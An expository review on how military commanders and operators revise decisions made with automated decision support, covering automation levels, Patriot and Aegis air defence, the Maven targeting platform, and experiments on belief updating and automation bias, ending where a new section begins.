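# Human revision of decisions under automated decision support in military command

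## Revising a command decision, and the systems that advise on it

Military commanders and weapon operators make many decisions before they have all the facts, and increasingly with advice from software. Revision means changing or cancelling a decision already made, because of new information or a second look at the old information. A decision support system is software that presents, filters or ranks information, or recommends a course of action, for a person who makes the final decision. The practical question is whether someone who has decided with such a system's help can still revise the decision when better information comes in.

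Early on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester detected a fast radar contact heading out to sea from the shore, 21 miles to the west. Within a minute, the operations room had judged it to be a Silkworm anti-ship missile and launched two Sea Dart missiles, which destroyed it, according to the official despatch in The Gazette. Suppose a radio call just after the launch had identified the contact as a friendly aircraft. Someone in the operations room would have had to hear the call, believe it over the radar picture, and find a way to stop two missiles in flight. In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg did mistake friendly aircraft for missiles and fired at two US Navy jets, Task & Purpose reported.

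A command decision can be revised only if contrary information reaches someone with the authority to act on it, that person gives it weight against a judgement already made, and there is time and a means to stop. Even an open-minded captain cannot respond to a message that went to another ship. The later sections examine where each condition fails.

The time available to revise a decision depends on the commitment point, after which the decision can no longer be undone, or only with great difficulty. An air defence crew may reach that point seconds after its first judgement. For a planned strike on a building, it may be days or weeks away, but perhaps nobody will reconsider the decision in the meantime.

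Revision is good only if people change the decisions they ought to change and leave the others alone. According to the despatch, Gloucester's contact really was a Silkworm, and a crew that had held its fire because of a mistaken radio call might have lost a ship.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Much of this work is supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes occasionally. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe how highly automated aircraft and missile systems have moved military operators from direct manual control towards planning and decision-making. The operator gives commands to a computer, which runs the process through sensors and actuators and shows its progress on a display.

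How much the computer takes over varies a great deal. The usual yardstick is a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out the recommended option if the person approves |
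| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels 3 to 6 cover most of the systems that matter here.

Cummings and colleagues discuss a level 3 display for assigning missiles to missions, in which a search algorithm narrows the possible assignments and the operator sees the result as a graphic. At level 2, the operator had to read detailed, lightly filtered lists of missile capabilities and mission requirements. In preliminary trials, military users generally agreed that the level 2 display gave them too much work, but they also felt that the level 3 display held too little detail for them to understand the problem completely. This lack of detail matters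 for revision because an operator who never saw the discarded options will have trouble going back to one of them.

At level 4, the software suggests a single answer. In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, to identify the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026), but a person still had to order the strike.

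The Patriot air defence system has a mode at each of the next two levels. In its semi-automatic mode, level 5, an operator must approve each launch, which engineers call management by consent. In its automatic mode, level 6, the system launches unless the operator rejects the computer's decision within about 15 seconds. This is management by exception. Cummings and colleagues judge this veto window too short for an operator to sort out false radar targets and also check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

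Moving one step up the scale, from level 5 to level 6, reverses the effect of an operator's hesitation. Under management by consent, hesitating stops the launch, at least for now, whereas under management by exception it lets the missile go. An operator whose doubt would have been enough to prevent a shot in the first mode must therefore decide firmly and quickly to stop it in the second.

Reducing automation can also make decisions less safe. Cummings and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the aviation researcher Charles Billings, list problems with both too much and too little automation. With too much, people lose skill and lose track of the situation, the system may handle novel events badly, and taking over by hand is slow and difficult. With too little, routine tasks under time pressure overload people's memory, their own biases affect their decisions, and results vary from one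 occasion to the next. For example, a crew working out by hand which of thirty radar tracks is a missile has little attention left for a message that contradicts its first guess.

The scale also omits how a person or machine can undo an action, covering only how they arrive at one. Two systems could both be at level 5 even if only one allowed the operator to recall or divert a weapon after approval.

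### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number for a whole system hides a good deal, so the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000 to divide a task into stages. Cummings and colleagues apply the division to military networks:

- gathering information, for example monitoring friendly forces and surveillance networks
- analysing it, which includes data fusion: filtering raw reports from many sources and grouping them for display
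- deciding, which covers planning, replanning and allocating resources
- acting on the decision

Each stage can have its own level of automation. A targeting system might automate information gathering almost entirely, do most of the analysis, offer ranked options at the decision stage, and act only on a human order. Officials can truthfully say that a human decides in such a system, but nearly everything that person knows about the target has come through the two automated stages. If the fusion software has merged two radar tracks or filtered out a report that did not fit, the person has full authority to overrule the system but has been given no reason to do so.

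The first condition for revision can therefore fail even when nobody is at fault at the moment of decision. The contrary information existed, and a sensor may have recorded it, but it never reached the screen.

### How people go wrong with automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, an operator fires on an aircraft that the display marks as hostile, although its height and speed suggest otherwise. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

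Commentary on the Iran war often uses the term more loosely. Klare, for instance, applies it to increased reliance on AI targeting itself. The narrower sense is more useful, because it is sensible to rely on a system that is usually right. The problem is continuing to rely on it despite evidence that a particular output is wrong.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. It makes revision harder to measure, because an operator who often overrides the computer may be exercising judgement or may simply dislike the computer. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often the overrides were right as well as how many there were.

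Situation awareness means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1995. An operator can reach one level without the next, for example by seeing every track on the screen but not understanding that one is a jet returning to its carrier. People who watch a task instead of doing it tend to lose some of this awareness, and they intervene more slowly and less effectively when they have to. This out-of-the-loop problem is most severe in management by exception, where the operator only watches until a decision is suddenly needed.

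### Air defence: Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army and several allies use against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them and selects the ones to engage, and its launchers fire interceptors in one of the two modes described above. In the mid-2000s, Cummings and colleagues wrote that crews typically left the system in automatic mode.

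Aegis does comparable work at sea, linking a warship's radar, combat information centre displays and missiles. The American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting group, compared the crew's use of it to air traffic control. Cruisers with Aegis often act as the air defence command post for a group of ships, so a wrong label on one cruiser's screen can affect the other ships in the group.

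Both systems use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that queries aircraft and marks those that reply correctly as friendly. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of a threat, because an enemy missile will not reply, but neither will a friendly jet with a faulty transponder.

Automation in air defence is justified because an anti-ship missile may leave a crew a minute or less to respond, and waiting for a full human review would sometimes mean losing the ship. The same shortage of time makes a wrong engagement hard to call back.

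### Target development: the Maven Smart System

Target-development software works over a longer period. The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage, and the data company Palantir now builds the platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Maven first combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models then search the imagery and put a yellow box around each potential target, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the available strike assets, which the user can compare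 by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects.

Commanders can also have Maven generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Klare writes that after an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

One argument for Maven as an aid to judgement is that it reduces tedious work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time obtaining data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, people could in principle spend far more time questioning and rechecking their conclusions.

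CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. Its most striking evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. That is a remarkable gain in productivity, but it does not measure how many wrong targets the smaller cell would have caught. Many of the 2,000 presumably transferred data between systems by hand, and some may have noticed when an entry looked wrong. It is hard to tell how much of that informal checking was lost with the smaller staff.

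The pace of the Iran war makes human revision of command decisions a pressing issue. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, or about 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, as stating that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His assurance does not cover the information those humans receive, which seems to have been at fault in the February strike on a school in Minab. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, US intelligence maps had failed to show that the site had been converted to civilian use.

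Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon figures in Harper's report. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). It is now also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

The language models inside Maven have changed too. Palantir brought Anthropic's Claude to classified networks in late 2024, and Claude powered Maven's language functions into 2026. These functions let users ask questions in ordinary language, work with uploaded documents, and look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Anthropic then refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. By September 2026,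 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had told reporters that Maven left Claude "months ago"; its users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent wrote in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael said that users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both, but he did not compare the models' errors. That comparison would help someone decide when to doubt the advice, because whatever users had learned about where Claude tended to go wrong may not hold for its replacements.

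### Planning tools that propose courses of action

A course of action is a plan for carrying out a task, which a commander can adopt, alter or reject. Maven already includes software that drafts these plans. According to Klare, the software generated options for strike units in the Iran war, covering the direction of attack and the munitions to use. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible responses.

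Palantir's 2023 demonstration video illustrates the intended routine, though it showed planned features in an invented scenario. An analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives information and proposed courses of action, and moves parts of the chosen plan forward in the same window.

Tools that draft plans in minutes could make revision easier. Staff who have spent two days on a plan have reason to resist news that spoils it, and they have less reason if they can get a new draft quickly. But a plan rests on many earlier judgements about where the enemy is and what he wants, and a redraft from the same stored data will repeat any that are wrong. Someone has to notice which judgement is wrong and correct it before asking for the new plan.

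## How people update a first judgement as evidence arrives

People held on to wrong first judgements, and sometimes gave up right ones too easily, long before software began to advise them. Experiments without machine advice give a baseline for judging what a decision support system adds. In some, people keep their first judgement despite a good deal of contrary evidence, while in others they give too much weight to whatever they heard last.

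### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 that allows for both results. Their belief-adjustment model treats a belief as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Each new piece of evidence has a strength between −1 and +1, and is negative if it counts against the belief. The person starts from the current belief and adjusts it:

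new belief = old belief + weight × evidence

The weight given to a new item of evidence equals the old belief if the item is contrary, and one minus the old belief if it is supporting. The stronger the belief, the more a contrary item lowers it and the less a supporting item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

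Suppose a watch officer initially puts the probability that an unknown aircraft is hostile at 0.5. One report, perhaps that the aircraft is descending towards the ship, supports this possibility with a strength of +0.6. Another, perhaps that the aircraft is on a commercial air route, counts against it with a strength of −0.6.

| Order of reports | After the first report | After the second report |
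|---|---|---|
| Support first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Support last | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

Given the same two reports, the officer thinks the aircraft is probably not hostile when they arrive in one order and probably hostile when they arrive in the other. Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the latest report has the most influence.

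Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, two equally strong reports that point in opposite directions leave a starting probability of 0.5 unchanged, whichever comes first. A report that is four times as likely to arrive if the aircraft is hostile raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and an equally strong report on the other side brings it back to 0.5. The officer in the model also moves to 0.8 after the first report, but then drops too far, to 0.32, after the second.

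The gap between the two final beliefs is 0.36, the product of the two strengths, whatever the starting belief. Two reports with strengths of +0.2 and −0.2 would leave a gap of only 0.04, so order matters most when strong reports conflict. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence (1993)* describes experiments that fit this. Recency was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in strength, and it persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task.

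In the model, order makes no difference if all the evidence points the same way. Supporting items with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 raise the officer's belief from 0.5 to 0.86, whichever comes first. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process (1990)* sets out this prediction for auditors, who also judge a claim as evidence arrives piece by piece.

Under other conditions, early evidence has more influence than later evidence, which is called a primacy effect. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy in long series of evidence, because people become less sensitive to each new item. If the second report in the example has only half its normal effect, the officer ends at 0.56 when the supporting report comes first and at 0.44 when it comes last. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected primacy in short series of simple items when people give a single judgement at the end, because the first item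 then sets the starting point and people combine the rest into one adjustment.

If the model is right, an air defence crew that reassesses a radar track after every report risks giving too much weight to the latest one. An intelligence staff reading hundreds of reports over several weeks would be more at risk of giving too much weight to its first impression.

The model describes average behaviour, and many people may not follow it. In an experiment by Sarnoff, only a quarter to a third of participants showed an order effect. They overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with their prior belief. Participants also reached more extreme beliefs when they updated signal by signal than when they saw a summary of the same information.

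### Patriot officers and the order of reports

Leonard Adelman, a decision researcher at George Mason University, and his colleagues tested whether the order of information affects Patriot officers' decisions. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) gave officers the same information in different sequences on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how officers identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took. The order of reports could therefore affect whether a crew fired, as well as how confident it was.

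In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman concludes from this research that the latest information outweighs an officer's first impression unless the officer can explain that information away. The pattern held for experienced officers working alone and in teams of two.

Suppose an aircraft gives a correct IFF reply and then leaves its assigned corridor. An officer who already thinks it is friendly can attribute this to bad weather or battle damage. If the aircraft is outside the corridor first and replies correctly afterwards, the reply is hard to explain away, so the officer is likely to relabel the aircraft as friendly. Both sequences end with the same label, although the simple formula would give a different answer for each.

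Perrin and colleagues (2001) found that the order in which experienced US Navy tactical action officers received information affected their judgements in a simulation of a ship's defences.

Some order effects are rational, because the order of events often changes what they mean. An aircraft that turns away after a radio warning is behaving differently from one that had already turned. The Patriot result is troubling to the extent that the sequence reflected only the times at which the reports happened to reach the officer.

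### Intelligence analysts and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to give such evidence more weight. People show this bias even without a machine. Automation bias, which depends on one, is an additional effect.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, tested how US Army intelligence analysts update a first judgement as evidence arrives. The analysts worked in pairs on a battlefield scenario in which the enemy could attack along any of three routes. They chose the most likely route and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 intelligence items. In each round, three items supported one of the two leading routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral. After every round the analysts gave a new estimate, and at the end they rated how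 far each of the 45 items supported or contradicted their choice.

The analysts were generally confident whichever route they had chosen at first, and their confidence tended to rise as items came in. They usually recognised when an item contradicted their choice, but gave such items less weight than supporting ones. They often treated contradicting items as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate enemy deception.

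Bias may not explain all of the rise in confidence. No items supported the third route, so even an unbiased analyst could have moved some confidence from it to the two leading routes. The unequal weighting is harder to explain without bias, because each leading route had the same number of supporting items.

Analysts have some reason to discount a report that contradicts a well-supported belief. Such a report is more likely to be mistaken than one that agrees with the belief, and enemies do plant false information. Discounting is a mistake when the belief rests on little evidence, or when an analyst dismisses each contrary report separately without asking why there are so many.

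Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, looked more closely at where confirmation bias enters. Most earlier laboratory tests had used fewer than ten pieces of evidence, so they chose a more complex problem, the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, weighed three possible explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. They also rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted each explanation.

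Participants misread the direction of the evidence in only 14 of 984 ratings of items that the researchers considered informative. Their bias was in how much weight they gave the evidence. The more confident they were in an explanation, the more favourably they rated the next round's evidence for it (combined correlation 0.31). The correlation was weaker among the experienced analysts (0.23) than among the others (0.47).

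In military command, this means an officer can read a contrary report, describe it accurately and agree that it is contrary, yet barely change their first judgement. Checking that the officer has seen and understood the report would not reveal this.

The same experiment gave weaker evidence that people stick with their first choice. The researchers arranged the items so that the early rounds favoured the ramming and planted-device explanations, but the full set favoured friction. After the last round, ramming still had the highest average score, both among participants who used a structured rating method and among those who did not. But participants weighed many items differently from the researchers, so some may have had good reason to keep their answer. Individuals also varied widely. Between the first and last rounds, one took 42 points away from friction and another added 40.

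It is less clear how far people also search for evidence in a biased way. Tolcott and colleagues reported that their analysts sought confirming evidence. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, which covers three studies, reports that people's preferences had no effect on the information they selected but did bias how they evaluated it, both before and after they made a choice. The evaluation bias appears in all these experiments and is better established than the search bias.

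Making a choice may itself create some of the bias. TheScienceBreaker's *Our own choices generate biases for subsequent decisions* describes work in which people judged simple moving patterns on a screen. Once they had committed to a category, they tended to interpret new information in its favour, even though the patterns had no personal meaning for them. If the same holds in an operations room, requiring a crew to label a track early could make the label harder to change later. The crew may still have to label it early, because other ships need to know what it thinks the track is.

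### Recognition-primed decision

The psychologist Gary Klein approached the subject from the other end, by asking how experienced people manage to decide well under pressure. Experienced firefighters told him and his colleagues in the 1980s that they simply acted, without deliberately choosing between options. His recognition-primed decision model, which Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, sets out, works roughly as follows:

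1. The expert recognises the situation as a familiar type.
2. Recognition brings with it a likely goal, the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual response.
3. The expert imagines carrying out that response. If it seems workable, the expert acts. If it has a flaw, the expert adjusts it or considers another.
4. If events do not match the expectation, the expert reconsiders what type of situation this is.

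The expert takes the first workable option rather than looking for the best one. In traditional military planning, a staff instead develops several courses of action, usually three, and compares them against set criteria. Kobus, Proctor and colleagues (2000), in *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Environment*, cite military studies which found that people rarely follow this procedure in the field, where time is short and information unreliable.

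In recognition-primed decision, the failed expectation in step 4 triggers revision. One weakness is that an expert who considered only one plan must start again if it fails, whereas a staff that compared three has two others to fall back on.

Kobus and colleagues tested 52 Marines on a simulated command-post problem. Each played a battalion commander preparing for a night offensive. As reconnaissance reports came in, the enemy appeared in an area that friendly forces supposedly held, so the original orders no longer fit the situation. The Marines had to pick the decisive point on the map and then issue new orders. They could change their chosen point at any time.

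Participants with more than 90 days of command-post experience took an average of 12.6 minutes to settle on a decisive point, against 7.7 for the rest. They then chose a course of action in 3.1 minutes, against 6.8. Their choices matched the recommended solution 87 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the less experienced group. The solution came from a published book of tactical exercises, so the score measures agreement with expert opinion, not success in battle.

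This fits Klein's account of experts, who put most of their effort into understanding the situation and little into comparing options. Experienced Marines changed their decisive point about as often as the others did, so there is no sign that they were more willing to change their minds.

Leins, Leonard and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation*, tested revision more directly. They put 115 soldiers into 30 groups of three or four and showed each group pictures of scenes such as a village road. After the group rated the threat in a picture, up to four new details appeared, one every six seconds. One detail, such as disturbed earth that might hide a bomb, mattered far more than the others. Any soldier could stop the sequence to propose a new assessment. A reassessment counted as on time if it came after the important detail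 appeared and before the next one did.

Groups with deployment experience timed their reassessments better than inexperienced groups in familiar military scenes, but not in medical scenes, where the task was to judge how ill a patient was. Across all groups, 45 percent of reassessments were on time without time pressure and 35 percent with it. Inexperienced groups accounted for most of the drop. The researchers were surprised that time pressure made these groups reassess late rather than early.

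The experienced soldiers were all infantrymen, while the others came from about twenty specialties, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to their jobs rather than deployment. The important detail in the military scenes was also always a sign of danger. The experiment therefore shows when soldiers raise an alarm, but not when they accept that a supposed threat is harmless, which an air defence crew may need to do.

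### Where the two accounts disagree

If Klein is right, experience should make people better at revising their judgements in familiar situations, because experts have more exact expectations and notice sooner when one fails. If confirmation bias is the stronger influence, even experts should give too little weight to contrary reports, and people should be more confident than mixed evidence justifies.

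The results of Leins and colleagues support Klein's view, including the finding that experience did not carry over to unfamiliar scenes. The Army analysts' behaviour supports the bias account, since they were professionals doing a version of their own job. The Iowa experiment falls between the two, because more experienced participants showed a weaker bias but were not free of it.

Adelman's finding about explaining away suggests how both could be true. Klein's expert reconsiders when an expectation fails, but someone must first decide that it has failed. The Army analysts received three items for the rival route in each round, scattered among a dozen others, and could dismiss each one as irrelevant or planted, whereas disturbed earth on a road is harder to dismiss. A commander may therefore respond faster to one striking report than to several weak ones, even if the weak ones together are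 stronger evidence. This would explain much of the disagreement, but it remains a guess because none of these experiments compared the two cases directly.

The amount of evidence probably matters too. Hogarth and Einhorn's experiments varied two critical items, while the Army analysts had 45 items and the Iowa participants had 60. Cheikes and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason their participants favoured early information when most research on order effects had found recency.

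### Waiting for more information

A commander who is unsure can wait, but waiting is also a decision because the situation continues to develop. Waiting makes sense only if the information is likely to arrive before the commitment point, could change the decision, and is valuable enough to justify the delay. If a crew has 40 seconds left to intercept a missile, waiting ten seconds for an IFF reply may be reasonable, but waiting for a report that is a minute away means deciding not to fire. For a strike planned three days ahead, waiting a day for a new photograph may do almost no harm, unless the target is about to move.

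Inexperienced people seem more inclined to wait when waiting gains them little. In an earlier experiment that Kobus and colleagues describe, Marines read about an uncertain but unchanging situation and could either act or wait for more information. Those with little command-post experience were more likely to wait, contrary to Marine Corps doctrine, which favours acting as quickly as possible. When the situation was changing and reports kept arriving, the experienced Marines spent longer on assessment. They may have waited because they knew which updates to expect.

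Uncertainty also delayed action in the command-post simulation. Marines who began with old, sparse intelligence took an average of 18.3 minutes to start writing orders, against 7.8 minutes for those who began with fresher reports. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the first group entered 90 minutes earlier on the scenario's accelerated clock and so waited longer for the surprise.

People may not be able to use more information even when it arrives in time. The US Army Research Laboratory and several partners tested this in two experiments published in 2016. In the first, 24 civilian employees directed four units around a grid map to capture hidden targets. They received one, five or nine reports on each target's position. Each report had a 50 percent chance of being right and was otherwise one square off, so several reports together were often enough to locate the target.

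Participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and the differences were not statistically significant. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with more of them, so the extra reports did contain useful information. The program also redirected a moving unit as soon as later reports showed that its destination was wrong. Participants could do the same, but on average the extra reports did not help them. The researchers measured speed rather than accuracy itself, because a target stayed in place until somebody found it.

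In the second experiment, 28 pairs of students worked as an intelligence officer and an operations officer. In some pairs, both partners could see all of each other's information, while in others each saw only what their role required. Sharing everything did not make the pairs significantly faster, but it lowered their ratings of their own situation awareness, from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and of their trust in each other, from 3.76 to 3.42. The lower ratings may only mean that people felt less sure of themselves, which is not necessarily bad for revising a judgement.

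People's beliefs about their sources made a larger difference. One source was right 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Pairs took an average of 11.2 seconds to capture a target with correct reliability labels and 13.2 seconds without labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Swapping the labels gave pairs reason to distrust the better source, even when it was correcting a mistake, and raised the average to 17.0 seconds.

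## Why people follow wrong advice from a machine

In the target-capture experiment, swapped labels made pairs of students distrust a source that was usually right. With automated advice, the more familiar problem is that people keep relying on a usually correct source when it is wrong. Often the evidence against the advice is on the same screen, so it has reached someone with the authority to act on it, but that person does not change the decision.

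### Attention and a record of being right

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on automation bias and explains it mainly as a problem of attention rather than of weighing evidence badly. In this account, automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of a process that a machine is running. Complacency appears when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they normally do in a busy operations room. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

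Operators come to follow wrong advice gradually. An operator with several tasks cannot give all of them full attention, and checking the machine's advice takes attention from the others. If the advice has been right every time, the operator checks it a little less. Usually nothing bad follows, because the advice is usually right, and the lighter check becomes a habit. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop. It also describes an opposing loop, in which discovering an error lowers the operator's trust and leads the operator to check more again.

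Checking less can be sensible. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 50 times and a full check takes 20 seconds. The operator spends nearly 17 minutes on checks for every error caught, which delays other work. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much harm the error would do. But operators get into the habit of checking less because errors are rare, with little regard to how serious an error would be. An operator who has learned to check lightly on hundreds of routine tracks may check just as lightly when the next track is an airliner.

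The corrective loop also depends on the operator finding out about the error. In the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so operators could see the error within about a minute. An intelligence analyst may learn months later that a strike hit the wrong building, or never learn it. In the meantime, the software appears to have made no mistake, and the analyst has no reason to go back to fuller checks.

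### How often people follow a faulty aid

The most cited figures on automation bias come from an experiment with a simulated flying task, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

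Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, or 41 percent. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92, or 65 percent, of its six wrong instructions, even though gauges that they knew to be right contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six.

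The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly, but lost about two on the events it missed and four on its wrong instructions. At these rates, the aid would stop improving the overall score if it failed on roughly one event in five, provided that people relied on it as much as before. But this calculation counts every event equally, and shooting down one friendly aircraft would outweigh handling eleven more routine tracks correctly.

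Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). They answered the question afterwards, so some may have been explaining to themselves what they had just done. Overrating the aid does not explain the errors, because students on average guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent.

Adding a second person made no significant difference to omission or commission errors when Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, in imitation of a co-pilot's other duties, so the pair did not have much more free attention. Putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction did not help, nor did telling students that they must verify. Teaching students about both kinds of error beforehand helped a little. Those students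 followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". The special training cut errors by about a third, but the students who received it still followed more than two out of six wrong instructions.

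### Three ways to make the same error

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak bias, in which people do not consult the evidence against a machine's wrong advice, from strong bias, in which they know the evidence and follow the advice anyway. People who have not looked at the evidence may revise their decision as soon as a colleague points it out, but those who have already discounted it need an argument for taking it seriously.

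Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with engine trouble. The flight computer indicated a fault in one engine, and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. They showed no overall preference for the computer and generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, who imagined a car whose computer and gauges gave conflicting readings, also showed no overall preference. Skitka inferred that people in the flying task had followed wrong instructions because they had not checked, since people who see both sources side by side weigh them reasonably well.

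That inference was only partly right. The students in the scenarios had nothing else to do, and the text showed them both sources, so they could hardly miss either. Manzey and colleagues studied people while they were carrying out a task. They had 56 engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which ran by itself until a valve or a sensor failed. An aid then gave 42 of the students a diagnosis of the fault. They could test it by clicking on the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

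After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 students who followed the aid had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but accepted its diagnosis anyway.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had with the earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace, as though the readings had been what they expected.

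A second experiment, with 88 students, was built to find out whether these people had registered what they looked at. The researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked each student which readings they had checked and how the values compared. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

| Route to the error | What the student did | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking | Skipped at least one reading needed to test the diagnosis | 6 |
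| Looking without taking in | Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what it had shown | 4 |
| Discounting | Saw and remembered the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the nitrogen flow reading without taking it in reported that the flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. The actual flow was much lower. The one student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for ignoring it.

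Eleven people are too few to establish the proportions. The task also made discounting unlikely, because the readings flatly contradicted the aid and the students had spent hours learning what the readings meant. Military evidence is seldom so clear. The Army analysts in the experiment by Tolcott and colleagues dismissed contrary reports as neutral or as enemy deception, and an operator could more easily dismiss an ambiguous radar track. Discounting is probably more common in command posts than one case in eleven suggests.

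It is hard for supervisors to tell when an analyst has looked at information without taking it in, because this leaves the same record as a proper check. A log can show that an analyst opened the latest image of a building before approving it as a target, but not whether the analyst noticed what had changed. A better test is to ask the analyst, before the approval, what the image shows. That would not catch every failure, because a person can describe contrary evidence correctly and still give it too little weight, as participants in the Iowa experiment did.

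### Facts or a recommendation
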